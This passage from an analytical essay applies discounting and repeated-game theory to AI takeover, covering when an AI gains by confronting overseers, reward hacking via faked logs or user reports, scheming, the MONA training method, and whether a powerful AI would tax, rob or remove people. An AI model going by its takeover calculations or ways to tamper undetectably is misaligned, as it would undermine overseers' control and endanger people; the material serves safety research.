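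Saklakov cites Turner and colleagues for the claim that almost all reward functions favour confrontation, but their mathematics doesn't support a claim that strong. They prove their results for "most" reward functions only in the limited sense of their swapping argument. In the example with nine ways to run the workshop, one goal in ten favours closure even at d = 1.

### When a takeover can fail or provoke retaliation

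The assumption that a takeover always succeeds matters most for moderately patient agents. Suppose the AI succeeds with probability q, and the overseers shut it down immediately if it fails. With d = 0.99 and p = 0.01, an attempt that sacrifices no reward is worth 99q and compliance is worth about 50.3, so the AI needs a better than 51% chance of success. If the attempt sacrifices 20 steps' reward, the AI needs a 71% chance.

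A much more patient AI would accept far worse odds. With d = 0.9999, compliance is worth about 99 because shutdown is likely within a few hundred steps, while permanent control is worth 9,999. A free attempt is then worthwhile even with a 1% chance of success. This is the most worrying consequence of the model, since an agent that gambles at such odds can do a great deal of harm without being powerful.

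However, the prize is that large only if nobody retaliates after a successful takeover. Suppose the AI still faces a 0.1% chance per step that surviving opponents destroy it. Control is then worth about 909 instead of 9,999, and the AI needs an 11% chance of success. For the AI with d = 0.99, a takeover that is certain to succeed but only halves the risk, from 1% to 0.5%, is worthwhile if the AI gives up less than about 16 steps' reward to carry it out. If retaliation keeps the risk at 1%, the takeover is never worthwhile.

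The AI's reward per step may also fall after a takeover, though Saklakov assumes it stays the same. This could happen if people supply the AI's electricity or buy its work. With d = 0.99 and p = 0.01, even a takeover that is certain to succeed and involves no other loss leaves the AI worse off if it cuts the AI's reward per step by more than about 49%.

Saklakov expects the human response to make conflict more likely. In a simple game, the overseers either trust the AI or shut it down first, while the AI either cooperates or fights. If both sides know that the AI would gain by fighting, the overseers do best to shut it down first, and the AI, expecting this, fights. Peace is stable only if the AI would lose by fighting. An AI would lose by fighting if its goals treat harm to people as extremely bad, and then the length of its horizon no longer matters.

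But the calculation of the AI's gain treats the risk of shutdown as fixed, although the overseers choose it. If they could guarantee never to shut the AI down, it would lose C plus a step's reward by confronting them and gain nothing. At d = 0.99, a takeover leaves the AI worse off even when C is zero, once the risk falls below about 1 in 10,000 per step. However, overseers want to keep an off-switch in case the AI misbehaves, so the AI has little reason to believe such a guarantee. This is a commitment problem like the one between the workshop and the sawmill, except that here the weaker side makes the promise.

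### Short horizons as a safeguard

If longer horizons give agents more reason to seize control, developers could make AI systems safer by keeping their horizons short. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that developers would lose little by doing this. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a piece of software. Raising a country's income over a generation and taking over the world are both long-term goals, because they require plans that span years and involve many other agents.

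Barak and Edelman argue that humanity loses control only if powerful AIs with long-term goals exist and AIs with short-term goals cannot match them in several important fields. Otherwise, people could use short-term AIs to defend themselves, for instance by making computer systems harder to break into. Barak and Edelman accept that long-term AIs may exist but doubt that these systems would have a decisive advantage.

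One reason is that the world is hard to predict. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple rule a few days ahead, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further. Barak and Edelman expect the same of business and political strategy, so they expect AI to outperform human engineers by much more than it outperforms human chief executives. They cite Swedish army test scores, in which the heads of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2. This is weak evidence about far more capable planners, because the scores cover only the human range. Such planners could also choose strategies that do not depend on distant forecasts, like acquiring money and equipment that would be useful in almost any future.

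Barak and Edelman also argue that long-term behaviour is hard to train. If a system is rewarded only at the end of a task, and each action might lead to a dead end, few attempts at long tasks produce anything to learn from. If each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, about 60% of ten-step attempts reach the end, but only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts do. When they wrote, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since trained more capable systems over longer horizons, so this obstacle now offers less protection.

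Barak and Edelman's remaining argument is that short-term training never teaches an AI to sacrifice one score for another if it scores each task separately. For example, an AI that writes software and the tests for its own later work would not learn to accept a low score today for writing a faulty test in order to get easy high scores on every later task.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in *Mechanism 1* that separate scores can still lead to trouble. Developers can judge code an AI has written by reading it and asking the AI to explain its decisions, which Christiano calls process-based feedback. Or they can run the code and see what users report in the first hour, which is outcome-based feedback. Outcomes often reveal more, so developers have reason to rely on them. But an AI that learns from outcomes also learns that it can score well by altering logs, faking user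 reports or hiding faults. It needs no long-term goal to do this, since the deception can raise its score within the hour.

Correcting such tampering could then lengthen the AI's horizon. Suppose the company discovers the faked reports a month later and trains the AI on them as examples of mistakes. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that no one will discover within a month. In the second case, it now has a reason to care about what happens next month. Christiano compares this to overfitting, in which a system learns the particular test instead of the skill behind it. If 95% of AIs had short-term goals and tampered carelessly, while 5% had long-term goals and avoided getting caught, this correction would select the 5%.

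Christiano made what he called a wild guess of 40% that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques. He also considered it plausible that an AI with an unrelated long-term goal would perform well in training only to prevent training from changing that goal. Either could happen even if no developer wanted a far-sighted system.

In the exchange that followed, a critic objected that firms would notice tampering because it would hurt their profits. Christiano agreed, but thought that if a problem was common enough to affect profits, firms could quickly train it away without fixing its cause. One of the essayists compared a finished AI to a consultant with thousands of years of experience, who might need no further training on the job. Christiano answered that an AI which had learned to manipulate its measurements before deployment would probably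 continue afterwards. The disagreement depends on whether developers can tell an AI that has stopped tampering from one that has become better at hiding it, and Christiano thought careful developers could probably settle this with experiments.

Short-horizon systems might help with that work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims to gain power later. An AI has a reason to scheme only if its goals extend beyond the episode, the stretch of behaviour scored in training. Much safety research does not seem to require such goals. An AI can look for bugs in a codebase, run a brief experiment or test a system's security, and people can check each result fairly quickly. If enough of the research takes this form, developers could use short-horizon systems to learn how to make far-sighted ones safe.

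### Training an agent to look one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), a training method meant to keep the safety of a short horizon without losing the benefit of long-term plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for the rewards that follow it, even many steps later. MONA gives an action credit only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The overseer considers the action's long-term effects, but what happens later doesn't change the credit the action receives.

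A two-day example with invented numbers shows the difference. On the first day, the workshop agent writes a checklist for inspecting tables. On the second, it builds a table, which an inspector scores with that checklist. The expected score is 6 with an honest checklist and 10 with a lax one. Writing the checklist earns no reward, but ordinary training credits each checklist with the score it leads to, so the agent learns to write lax ones.

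Under MONA, the owner rates the checklist on the first day, and the second day's score does not affect that rating. A lax checklist earns less approval if the owner sees that it is lax. If the owner notices no difference, both versions earn the same approval, so the agent has no reason to prefer the lax one. The method can therefore work even when overseers fail to detect the trick.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. Two used language models on two-step tasks, one representing oversight that people delegate to an AI and the other reasoning that an AI hides in code. The third was a longer task on a grid in which the agent could tamper with a sensor. They found that MONA, without any extra information, can prevent multi-step reward hacking that ordinary reinforcement learning produces. In such hacking, the agent follows a plan that scores well without doing what the designers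 intended. The researchers built these small settings to contain a known trick, so the results are better evidence for the mechanism than for how well MONA would perform on real work.

If MONA brought d to 0 in Saklakov's formula, compliance would be worth r and confrontation −C, so the agent would never confront its overseers unless they approved of its doing so. But MONA changes only what training rewards, and an AI could still acquire a longer-term goal in some other way.

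David Lindner, a co-author of the MONA work, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that the method does not prevent all bad behaviour. The agent can still seek approval by bad means within a single step, for example by writing a checklist that looks more thorough than it is. MONA removes only the incentive to prepare a trick in one step and benefit from it in another.

The method also limits an agent to learning long-term strategies whose value the overseer can recognise in advance. A craftsman might find by trial and error that an odd-looking joint lasts longer, but a MONA agent would not learn to use it if the overseer disapproved of how it looked. Some researchers therefore question whether developers should accept this limit. If the AIs that help with safety research rarely use long-term tricks that people cannot see, other precautions, such as using weaker models, may give more protection for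 the same effort.

### Whether demand for longer tasks undoes the safeguard

Customers want AI systems to finish longer jobs, but a long job does not in itself require a long-term goal. Barak and Edelman picture a company whose leaders choose the strategy and give its AIs short tasks with measurable results. A project can last ten years even if no AI working on it gains anything from what happens after its own task ends.

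This arrangement is harder to keep up when people cannot judge the intermediate work. A developer may then find it easier to let the AI work for a month and reward it for the final result. Carlsmith distinguishes this from using short episodes to train a model to pursue goals that extend far beyond them. He thinks the length of the episodes and an effort to teach long tasks both affect the chance that a model develops goals that could lead to scheming. A modest advantage could be enough for most firms to adopt long-horizon systems. Christiano expects many organisations to reason that if they don't use these systems, someone else will.

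How long a task must be before it becomes dangerous depends on how much profit an AI would lose by taking over. For an AI with a fixed deadline and a 1% daily risk of shutdown, a takeover that costs one day's profit is worthwhile if the contract lasts at least 15 days. If the takeover costs a year's profit, the contract must last at least 465 days. A job of a few weeks therefore creates little incentive for an AI that would need a year to gain control. As AI systems become more capable and lose less profit by taking over, the same job could become long enough to make a takeover worthwhile.

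Developers also have safety reasons not to make a system entirely short-sighted. They want a model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb will not explode for ten years, so they want it to give some weight to distant harm. An agent can care about distant harm without seeking distant rewards for itself, but a training method that removed all interest in the future would remove that care along with the reward-seeking.

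Under commercial pressure, a developer could keep MONA but make each step longer. If the owner gives approval once a month instead of once a day, the workshop agent has a month to prepare a trick and benefit from it before the next rating. MONA does not discourage a plan that begins and ends within that month.

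## The view that even a far stronger agent gains by restraint

Some economists argue that patience makes a strong agent less dangerous when it lives off what the weak produce. A ruler who expects to take from people for many years has a selfish reason to keep them alive, fed and working, even if he shares none of their values. Developers who shorten an AI's horizon to make it safer assume instead that patience makes a strong agent more dangerous.

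### Bandits who stay

The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) by comparing two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit passes through a village once and takes everything, because anything he leaves will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit controls the village and expects to rob it every year. If he took the whole harvest, the villagers would have no reason to plant again, so he takes a regular share and keeps other bandits out.

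Suppose the villagers grow 100 sacks of grain when they keep everything, and one sack fewer for each percentage point the bandit takes. If he takes 90%, they grow 10 sacks and he gets 9. If he takes 50%, they grow 50 and he gets 25, which is the most he can collect in a year.

In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996), Martin McGuire and Olson added that such a ruler will also pay for some things his subjects need. If a bandit takes half the harvest, a dyke that adds 30 sacks a year brings him 15, so he builds it if it costs him less than 15 sacks a year. Olson called this stake in the village's output an encompassing interest. Because the stake is only partial, the bandit won't build the same dyke if it costs 20 sacks a year, although the village as a whole would gain 10.

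The bandit's restraint depends on his horizon. If he expects a rival to drive him out next month, he gains by taking everything now, as a roving bandit would.

### When people can punish or leave

Thompson applies this reasoning to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that wants people's zinc and gives no weight to their welfare. Thompson first supposes that the AI trades because it fears sanctions, and then supposes that people lose their protections.

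People will impose those sanctions only if doing so leaves them better off than accepting the loss. If a theft costs them 5, they will spend 3 to recover the zinc and impose a penalty, but they won't spend 8, and in that case the AI steals. It can therefore get away with thefts too small to be worth punishing. Thompson compares these to the crime that societies tolerate because perfect policing would cost too much.

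Now suppose the AI is too strong for anyone to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. People can move part of their zinc production to a neighbour's area. The local AI would rather steal than trade, because trading means paying for something it could take. But if it steals everything, people start to leave and never come back. A patient AI therefore skims, taking little enough that people prefer to stay.

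The threat to leave works only if some neighbour would steal less, since otherwise people gain nothing by moving. Thompson suggests a neighbour might have less use for zinc or be more benevolent.

Thompson also assumes that each AI has a monopoly on theft in its own area, so the AIs can't raid one another's territory. Without that monopoly, another AI would take whatever one left behind, and each would have reason to take everything, as a roving bandit does. The presence of rival AIs therefore protects people only if each AI's hold on its own territory is secure.

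### A ruler without rivals

If one AI dominates all the others, people have nowhere to go. Its choice is then between stealing everything and taxing, which leaves people enough that they keep producing. Let S be what the AI gets from stealing everything in the first period, s what it can steal in each later period from a population with little reason to work, and T what it collects in each period by taxing. With a discount factor d, taxing forever is worth T/(1 − d) and stealing is worth S + d·s/(1 − d). Taxing is at least as good when

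d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is the discounted value of the fall, from one period to the next, in what the AI can steal. The right side is what it gains today by stealing instead of taxing. The same condition determines whether an AI with rivals skims or steals.

Suppose stealing gives the AI S = 10 once and s = 1 in each later period, while taxing gives it T = 4 every period. The AI then taxes if its discount factor d is at least 6/9, or about 0.67. At d = 0.9, taxing is worth 40 and stealing 19, but at d = 0.5 taxing is worth only 8 and stealing 11.

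Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to gain by restraint, because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backup copies of itself. But it must also expect to stay in control. If an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 has a 40% chance of losing its territory in each period, its effective discount factor falls to about 0.59, and it steals. People who threaten its rule but can't end it may therefore make it more destructive.

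A fixed deadline would also change the outcome. An AI that knew which period was its last would tax until then and take everything at the end, as the workshop does with the sawmill's property. With a receding horizon of two periods, the AI would keep taxing, because its plan would always be to tax today and steal tomorrow, for a total of 14 instead of 11.

This kind of restraint can coexist with great cruelty. Thompson accepts that a rational slave-owner would follow the same logic, providing food, healthcare and education only where they raise the value of what the slaves produce. The argument gives the stronger agent no reason to spare people who can't work, unless harming them would make others work less.

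Thompson also argues that such a ruler may gain by limiting its own power, for example with a fixed tax schedule, because people produce more when they expect to keep more. Suppose a trusted cap on taxes raises the AI's income from 4 to 5 a period. The minimum discount factor at which it prefers taxing to stealing everything then falls from 0.67 to 0.56. An AI with d = 0.6 would keep to the cap if people trusted it, but would otherwise steal everything. No court could enforce the cap, so it would depend on people's trust and the AI's patience.

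### Payment in advance

Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that has only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same territory. The model draws on the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People foresee that the AI will take all of any surplus they produce, so they produce only enough to live on.

The AI cannot steal zinc that does not exist yet, but it can pay now for zinc that people will make later. Let E be the value to the AI of the zinc it would buy, I what it would gain by ignoring people and doing something else, and d its discount factor for the wait between payment and delivery. It pays in advance when

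d·E ≥ I, which means d ≥ I/E.

If the zinc is worth 6 and ignoring people is worth 3, the AI pays when d is at least 0.5. Otherwise it leaves them alone, and they live at subsistence level. So a known end to the relationship doesn't have to lead to theft. Even an AI with a fixed deadline has reason to pay in advance if the zinc will arrive in time to be useful.

However, the result depends on why people would deliver after being paid. In Thompson's model, people who break their promise keep the advance, but the AI seizes what little they have. Keeping the promise costs them nothing extra. If making the zinc cost them more than the seizure would, they would not deliver, and an AI that foresaw this would not pay them in advance.

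The AI must also prefer ignoring poor people to robbing them. Thompson argues that it would, because they have so little to steal and it has better uses for its energy and attention. But Thompson also assumes that the ruler without rivals gains more from repeatedly robbing an impoverished population than from trading with it. If the same were true of the AI, it would take people's food instead of paying them to produce more.

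### When people's resources are worth more than their work

Thompson claims that the worst outcome occurs only if sanctions, exit and patience all fail at once. This claim also depends on people remaining useful. In Thompson's models, the AI can take what people produce, but it has no option to remove them and work their land and mines with its own machines.

Suppose it has that option. It takes S at once, and from then on the resources yield R in each period without any people. This is worth S + d·R/(1 − d), so taxing is at least as good only when

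d(S − R) ≥ S − T.

The table keeps S = 10 and T = 4.

| Yield per period without people (R) | Lowest discount factor at which the AI keeps taxing | Effective horizon, in periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 7 |
| 3.9 | 0.98 | 61 |
| 4 or more | none | none |

The closer R comes to T, the more patient the AI must be to spare people. Once R reaches T, the AI does better by removing people at every discount factor, because it gets more in the first period and at least as much in every later one.

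Removal may also be expensive, which can make patience dangerous. Suppose R is 5, but the AI must first spend 30 on machines to replace the workers. It can still steal everything without replacing anyone, on the terms given earlier.

| Discount factor | Steal everything | Tax | Remove people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 8 | −15 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 40 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 109 | 400 | 475 |

If d is below 0.67, the AI steals from people because it is too impatient to care much about their future output. If d is between 0.67 and 0.96, it taxes them. If d is above 0.96, it removes them because it is patient enough to recover the cost of the machines that replace them. With these numbers, Thompson's argument holds only in the middle range.

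R could also rise over time. An AI that needs people to run a mine may tax them until its robots can do the work, so a long period of restraint would not show that people were safe.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. People could pay it to stop, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But they would need to own something the AI wanted and could not take. A powerful agent that was self-sufficient would have little reason to accept payment.

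### Harvesting a species to extinction

Fisheries economists have studied a similar choice. They often attribute extinction to open access, where each fleet, like a roving bandit, takes what it can before others do. Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, asked whether a single owner might also profit by wiping out a species.

Suppose one company owns 1,000 whales, the herd grows by 3% a year, and each whale brings a profit of 1 no matter when the company catches it. The company can catch 30 whales a year forever, or catch them all now and invest the 1,000. At 5% interest the investment yields 50 a year, so killing the whole herd is more profitable. At 2% it yields only 20, so the company keeps the herd. An owner who discounts at 5% a year has an effective horizon of about 21 years, but still exterminates the whales.

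This example is the linear case, in which every whale brings the same profit. The species is then hunted to extinction if the interest rate exceeds its growth potential and the last animals are still profitable to catch. Blue whales were at risk because their numbers recovered slowly compared with the return on other investments.

Catching the whole herd at once might create a glut of whale meat and lower the price per whale, which makes it less attractive. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser studied cases in which profit is not proportional to the catch. They found that when the interest rate is above the herd's growth potential, extinction is the best choice only if the herd starts small.

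However, a sole owner sometimes does best by harvesting a species to extinction, no matter how patient the owner is. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) shows that this holds at any discount rate for species that die out below a certain population size, if the initial stock is small enough.

People can bargain, move to a better owner or refuse to breed until someone pays them, which gives them protections that whales lack. But the comparison shows that exclusive, secure ownership is not enough to produce restraint. The owner must also earn more by keeping the population than by liquidating it and using the proceeds elsewhere.

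### Legal rights as a way to keep trade going

Thompson mostly considers AIs that are already too strong to punish. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) focus on an earlier stage, when an AI might defeat humanity but would risk heavy losses in trying. They propose giving such AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have.

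Under current law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it at will. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's therefore has a reason to resist, and the owner has a reason to replace it before it resists. Salib and Goldstein represent this as a prisoner's dilemma in which humans can attack by, for example, shutting the AI down or retraining it, and the AI can attack by permanently disempowering humans. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff.

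| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Both sides therefore attack. Threatening the AI with extra penalties does little to deter it, because it already expects its owner to shut it down. A treaty not to attack would not be credible, because no court could enforce it against the winner of a war.

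Small contracts are easier to enforce. An AI could supply a vaccine formula in exchange for computing time, and if either side cheated, the other could sue. In the model, each completed exchange gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that continued trade then becomes the better choice.

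Their calculation leaves out discounting, which they say would generally just increase the number of exchanges required. That is true only for a very patient agent. Permanent trade is worth 3/(1 − d), which reaches 5,000 only if the discount factor d is at least 0.9994 per exchange. At d = 0.9995, trade overtakes attack after about 3,600 exchanges. At d = 0.99, even permanent trade is worth only 300. This requirement is less demanding if exchanges are frequent, because at a thousand a day, 1,667 of them take less than two days.

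The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with a total of 5,000, however much it has already earned from trade. This assumption matters most in Salib and Goldstein's three-round example, where each round of cooperation adds 4 to both sides' totals and a successful attack leaves the attacker with 10. After two rounds each side has 8, so cooperating again would bring each total to 12 and seems better than attacking. But if the attacker kept its 8, it would finish with 18, so it would attack in the last round, and cooperation could break down in earlier rounds too. A war might destroy an AI's savings, but it could not take away the benefit of what the AI had already used. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation emerges only if the game has no preset number of rounds.

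Mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when the game has no preset end, as permanent defection does in the endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein therefore also see legal rights as a signal. If people grant an AI rights while they could still dominate it, they give up something valuable, which makes their peaceful intentions easier to believe.

Mutual dependence could change the payoffs even in a single round. Suppose an AI needs people to run its power stations, so a successful attack is worth only 2,500 to it. Peace is worth 3,000, so the AI does better by leaving people alone if they leave it alone. If people depend on the AI to the same degree, peace becomes an equilibrium. But the AI would need people for this only until machines could run the power stations.

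Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between them today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is limited evidence about a far stronger agent, because none of these groups could easily replace everyone on the other side.

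They also quote the historian Pieter Emmer on a case in which a strong institution destroyed trade. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business in Portugal. The Inquisition kept what it took while others bore much of the loss from reduced trade, so it lacked the encompassing interest that restrains Olson's stationary bandit. An AI that could seize one firm's assets without bearing the wider economic damage would be in a similar position.

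### Whether human work keeps its value

Trade can restrain an AI in the long run only if people still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could keep its value even if AIs became better than people at every task. They rely on comparative advantage, which means giving up less of other things to do a task than a trading partner would.

They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its computers so it could use every chip to search for primes. The better it became at finding primes, the more it would lose by using chips for anything else.

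An AI gains by hiring people only if they do not use up the resource it lacks. People do not need advanced chips to live, so an AI short of chips can gain by hiring them. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do the maintenance itself, seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

Comparative advantage also does not guarantee that people's work is worth more than what their resources could produce without them. Suppose a person's work is worth 3 a day to an AI, and the energy that keeps the person alive would be worth 5 to it. If the person owns the energy and the AI cannot take it, they can still trade. An agent powerful enough to take the energy would gain more by removing the person and using it, so R exceeds T in this case.

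Critics of the proposal add that an AI can build more chips and copy itself onto them. Each new chip may make the next one less valuable to the AI, which would lower the price it would pay for human work. Salib and Goldstein reply that copies still need hardware and electricity, so some shortage may persist. The outcome depends on which resource runs short, which is hard to predict.

Rights could also help an AI become powerful. It might trade honestly for years while it bought weapons or improved its own abilities, then attack once it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this risk, but expect conflict to come sooner without rights. They propose attaching duties to the rights, including a ban on AIs improving themselves without human oversight. The penalty for a violation would depend on how much it helped the AI escape control, even if the AI had not yet harmed anyone.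 These penalties would deter an AI only while people could still enforce them.

Another proposal is to make an attack less rewarding. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over, which would hurt the AI much more than it would hurt people. Suppose that, in the earlier example with S = 10 and T = 4, this reduced what an AI could earn without people from 4 a period to 3. An AI with a discount factor above 0.86 would then prefer to spare people. But the system would help only against an AI that could not disable it first.

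## Whether betrayal in the last round spreads to earlier rounds

Most of the reasons for restraint in the previous section depend on future trade. If the unravelling argument is right, a known last day rules out that trade from the first day and so removes those reasons. The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on every premise. Since the early 1980s, game theorists have relaxed the premises one at a time and found that cooperation can then often last until shortly before the end. Betrayal on the last day is harder to prevent.

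### When the last round can end in more than one way

Cooperation starts to unravel because both firms cheat on the last day whatever happened earlier, so neither can use that day to reward or punish the other. Suppose each firm also has a third choice, called "punish".

| | Sawmill cooperates | Sawmill defects | Sawmill punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −3, −3 |
| Workshop defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
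| Workshop punishes | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −2, −2 |

A firm that expects the other to punish gets −2 by punishing too and −3 by doing anything else. Mutual punishment is therefore an equilibrium of a single day, and so is mutual cheating. In a two-day contract, the firms can plan to deal honestly on the first day. If both do, they cheat on the second day and get 1 each. If either cheats on the first day, both punish on the second and get −2 each. A firm that cheats on the first day gains 2 that day and loses 3 the next, so both stay honest. Over ten days, the same plan produces nine honest days and a total of 28 for each firm, compared with 10 under unravelling.

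Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved more generally that if each player has two different equilibrium payoffs in a single round, as the firms do here with 1 and −2, a long enough game of known length can support almost any average payoff that an endless game with patient players could. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, found a weaker condition that is also necessary. At least one player must have two different equilibrium payoffs. Threats against that player can then induce it to reward or punish a second player, threats against those two can control a third, and so on.

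With the punish option available, the firms could also get stuck in an equilibrium where each earns less than it would if they all cheated every day.

The threat may also fail if the firms can talk. Suppose the workshop has cheated on the first day. Mutual punishment would now leave both firms with −2, while mutual cheating would give both 1, so both would gain by agreeing to skip the punishment. A workshop that expects this agreement will cheat. *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1993) shows that as games get longer, the set of average payoffs that survive such talks shrinks either to a single point or to outcomes that no alternative would improve for everyone. In the example, it shrinks to the payoff from mutual cheating. A threat is more credible if the firms rank the two last-day equilibria in opposite orders, because the injured firm then wants to carry it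 out.

Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, conclude that the length of a game matters less than what the players can threaten at its end. They give an example of an endless game in which cooperation unravels. Two players get 2 each for cooperating and nothing for defecting together, and a player who cheats an honest partner gets 5. The threat of permanent defection deters cheating if 2/(1 − d) is at least 5, so the discount factor d must be at least 0.6. If d starts near 1 and declines towards 0.5 over time, cooperation eventually becomes impossible. The date when this happens works like a known end, so the players defect from the first round. If the cheater gets 4 instead of 5, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough and cooperation can last forever.

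### When one player may be the reciprocating kind

People in experiments often cooperate for a while in games of known length. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues asked whether self-interested players could do the same. They dropped the assumption that each player knows the other is rational. In their model, one player thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move.

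Let q be the sawmill's estimate of the chance that the workshop is bound to tit-for-tat. In fact the workshop is free to choose. If it cheats after the sawmill has dealt honestly, the sawmill learns that it isn't bound. Backward induction then applies, so both firms cheat on every remaining day and each earns 1 a day. With n days left, including today, the workshop therefore gets at most 5 + (n − 1), or n + 4, by cheating today.

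Keeping up the pretence is worth more if enough days remain. The sawmill can deal honestly until the workshop cheats, and cheat from then on. This earns it 3n if the workshop really is bound to tit-for-tat and at least n − 1 if not, so its expected total is at least n − 1 + 2qn. A firm that copies its partner never falls more than 5 behind it, so the workshop can share in this total by playing tit-for-tat. After allowances for the worst cases, the workshop gets at least n − 8 + 2q(n − 2) by staying honest today. This exceeds n + 4 when

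n > 2 + 6/q.

This threshold does not depend on the length of the contract. Cheating brings a fixed gain, while the value of a good reputation grows by 2q with every day that remains. If q is 0.1, the workshop copies tit-for-tat as long as more than 62 days remain, whether the contract lasts 100 days or 10,000. During that time, a workshop that is only pretending behaves exactly like one that is bound, so the sawmill learns nothing from its honesty, and q is still 0.1 when the last 62 days begin.

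The sawmill might still cheat earlier, but each time it cheats for a day and then makes peace, it gets 5 one day and 0 the next instead of 3 on both. It would lose too much by doing this often. When q is 0.1, the proof shows that there are at most about 330 days on which either firm cheats, however long the contract is. In any equilibrium where no other equilibrium would be better for both firms, they cheat only in the last 63 days. Even these limits are higher than they need to be. For example, if the sawmill were certain that it faced tit-for-tat, the formula would allow cheating in the last nine days, although cheating would benefit the sawmill only on the last day.

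Cooperation can last even when the sawmill knows that the workshop is free to choose, as long as the workshop isn't sure that the sawmill knows. The workshop keeps pretending in the hope that the sawmill is fooled, and the sawmill acts as if it were, because it gains more that way than by exposing the pretence. Kreps and colleagues extend the example to longer chains of who knows what, and cooperation survives until near the end in each case.

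The effect depends on what the doubt is about, however. If the sawmill suspects only that the workshop prefers mutual honesty to cheating, cooperation requires the workshop to suspect the same of the sawmill. If only one firm is under suspicion, both cheat every day. Even when each suspects the other, permanent cheating remains an equilibrium. But a small chance that a firm plays tit-for-tat produces cooperation in every equilibrium of a long enough game. Other doubts can support almost any result. Benoît and Krishna's 1998 paper shows that a small chance that players are indifferent to every outcome is enough, even if such players appear only towards the end of the game.

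### When the players are not sure of the date

Uncertainty about the last day does not stop unravelling if both firms have the same information and know an upper limit, as with the workshop that closes on one of ten evenings. The situation is different when each side has private information. In *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012), one player receives the true number of rounds and the other receives a number that is five too low, and neither knows which one it has.

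Suppose the contract lasts 20 days, the workshop's notice reads 20 and the sawmill's reads 15. Once day 15 has passed, the sawmill knows that the contract ends on day 20. But the workshop thinks the sawmill's notice may read 25, in which case the contract runs to day 25. If day 20 is the last, the sawmill cheats that day, and the workshop gets 0 by being honest and 1 by cheating. If the contract runs to day 25, honesty on day 20 earns the workshop 3 a day for five days and then 5 for cheating on the last day, a total of 20, while cheating on day 20 leads to a total of only 10. If the workshop considers both cases equally likely, it expects 10 from honesty and 5.5 from cheating, so it stays honest through day 20. The sawmill therefore has no reason to cheat before day 20.

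Both firms know that the contract will end, and each knows that the other knows. To reason backwards from the end, they would need only a shared upper limit on how long it can last. In the experiment, mutual cooperation until the second-last round and permanent defection were both equilibria, and many subjects kept cooperating.

In theory, far less doubt is enough to make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Neyman 1999) proves that players can still cooperate when they always know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin and almost always know it exactly. They also know that the other knows, and so on, through a chain that grows with the length of the game but stays finite. Cooperation is possible because backward induction needs an infinite chain.

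### When nearly the best result is good enough

The economist Roy Radner relaxed the premise that players always take the most profitable option. He supposed that each firm is content with an average daily profit within some small amount of the best it could have got. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, work out when players would betray each other under this assumption.

A workshop that plans to deal honestly until the last day, unless the sawmill cheats first, will earn almost as much as it could have with perfect foresight. In the worst case, the sawmill cheats one day before the workshop would have. With perfect foresight, the workshop would have cheated a day before the sawmill, gaining 2 more that day and 1 more the next. Its plan therefore loses it at most 3 in total, or 0.003 a day over a 1,000-day contract. If it instead cheats on the first day when the sawmill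 would have stayed honest for 999 days, it loses nearly 2,000. Waiting is almost always close to the best choice, so a firm that ignores losses of 0.003 a day can wait.

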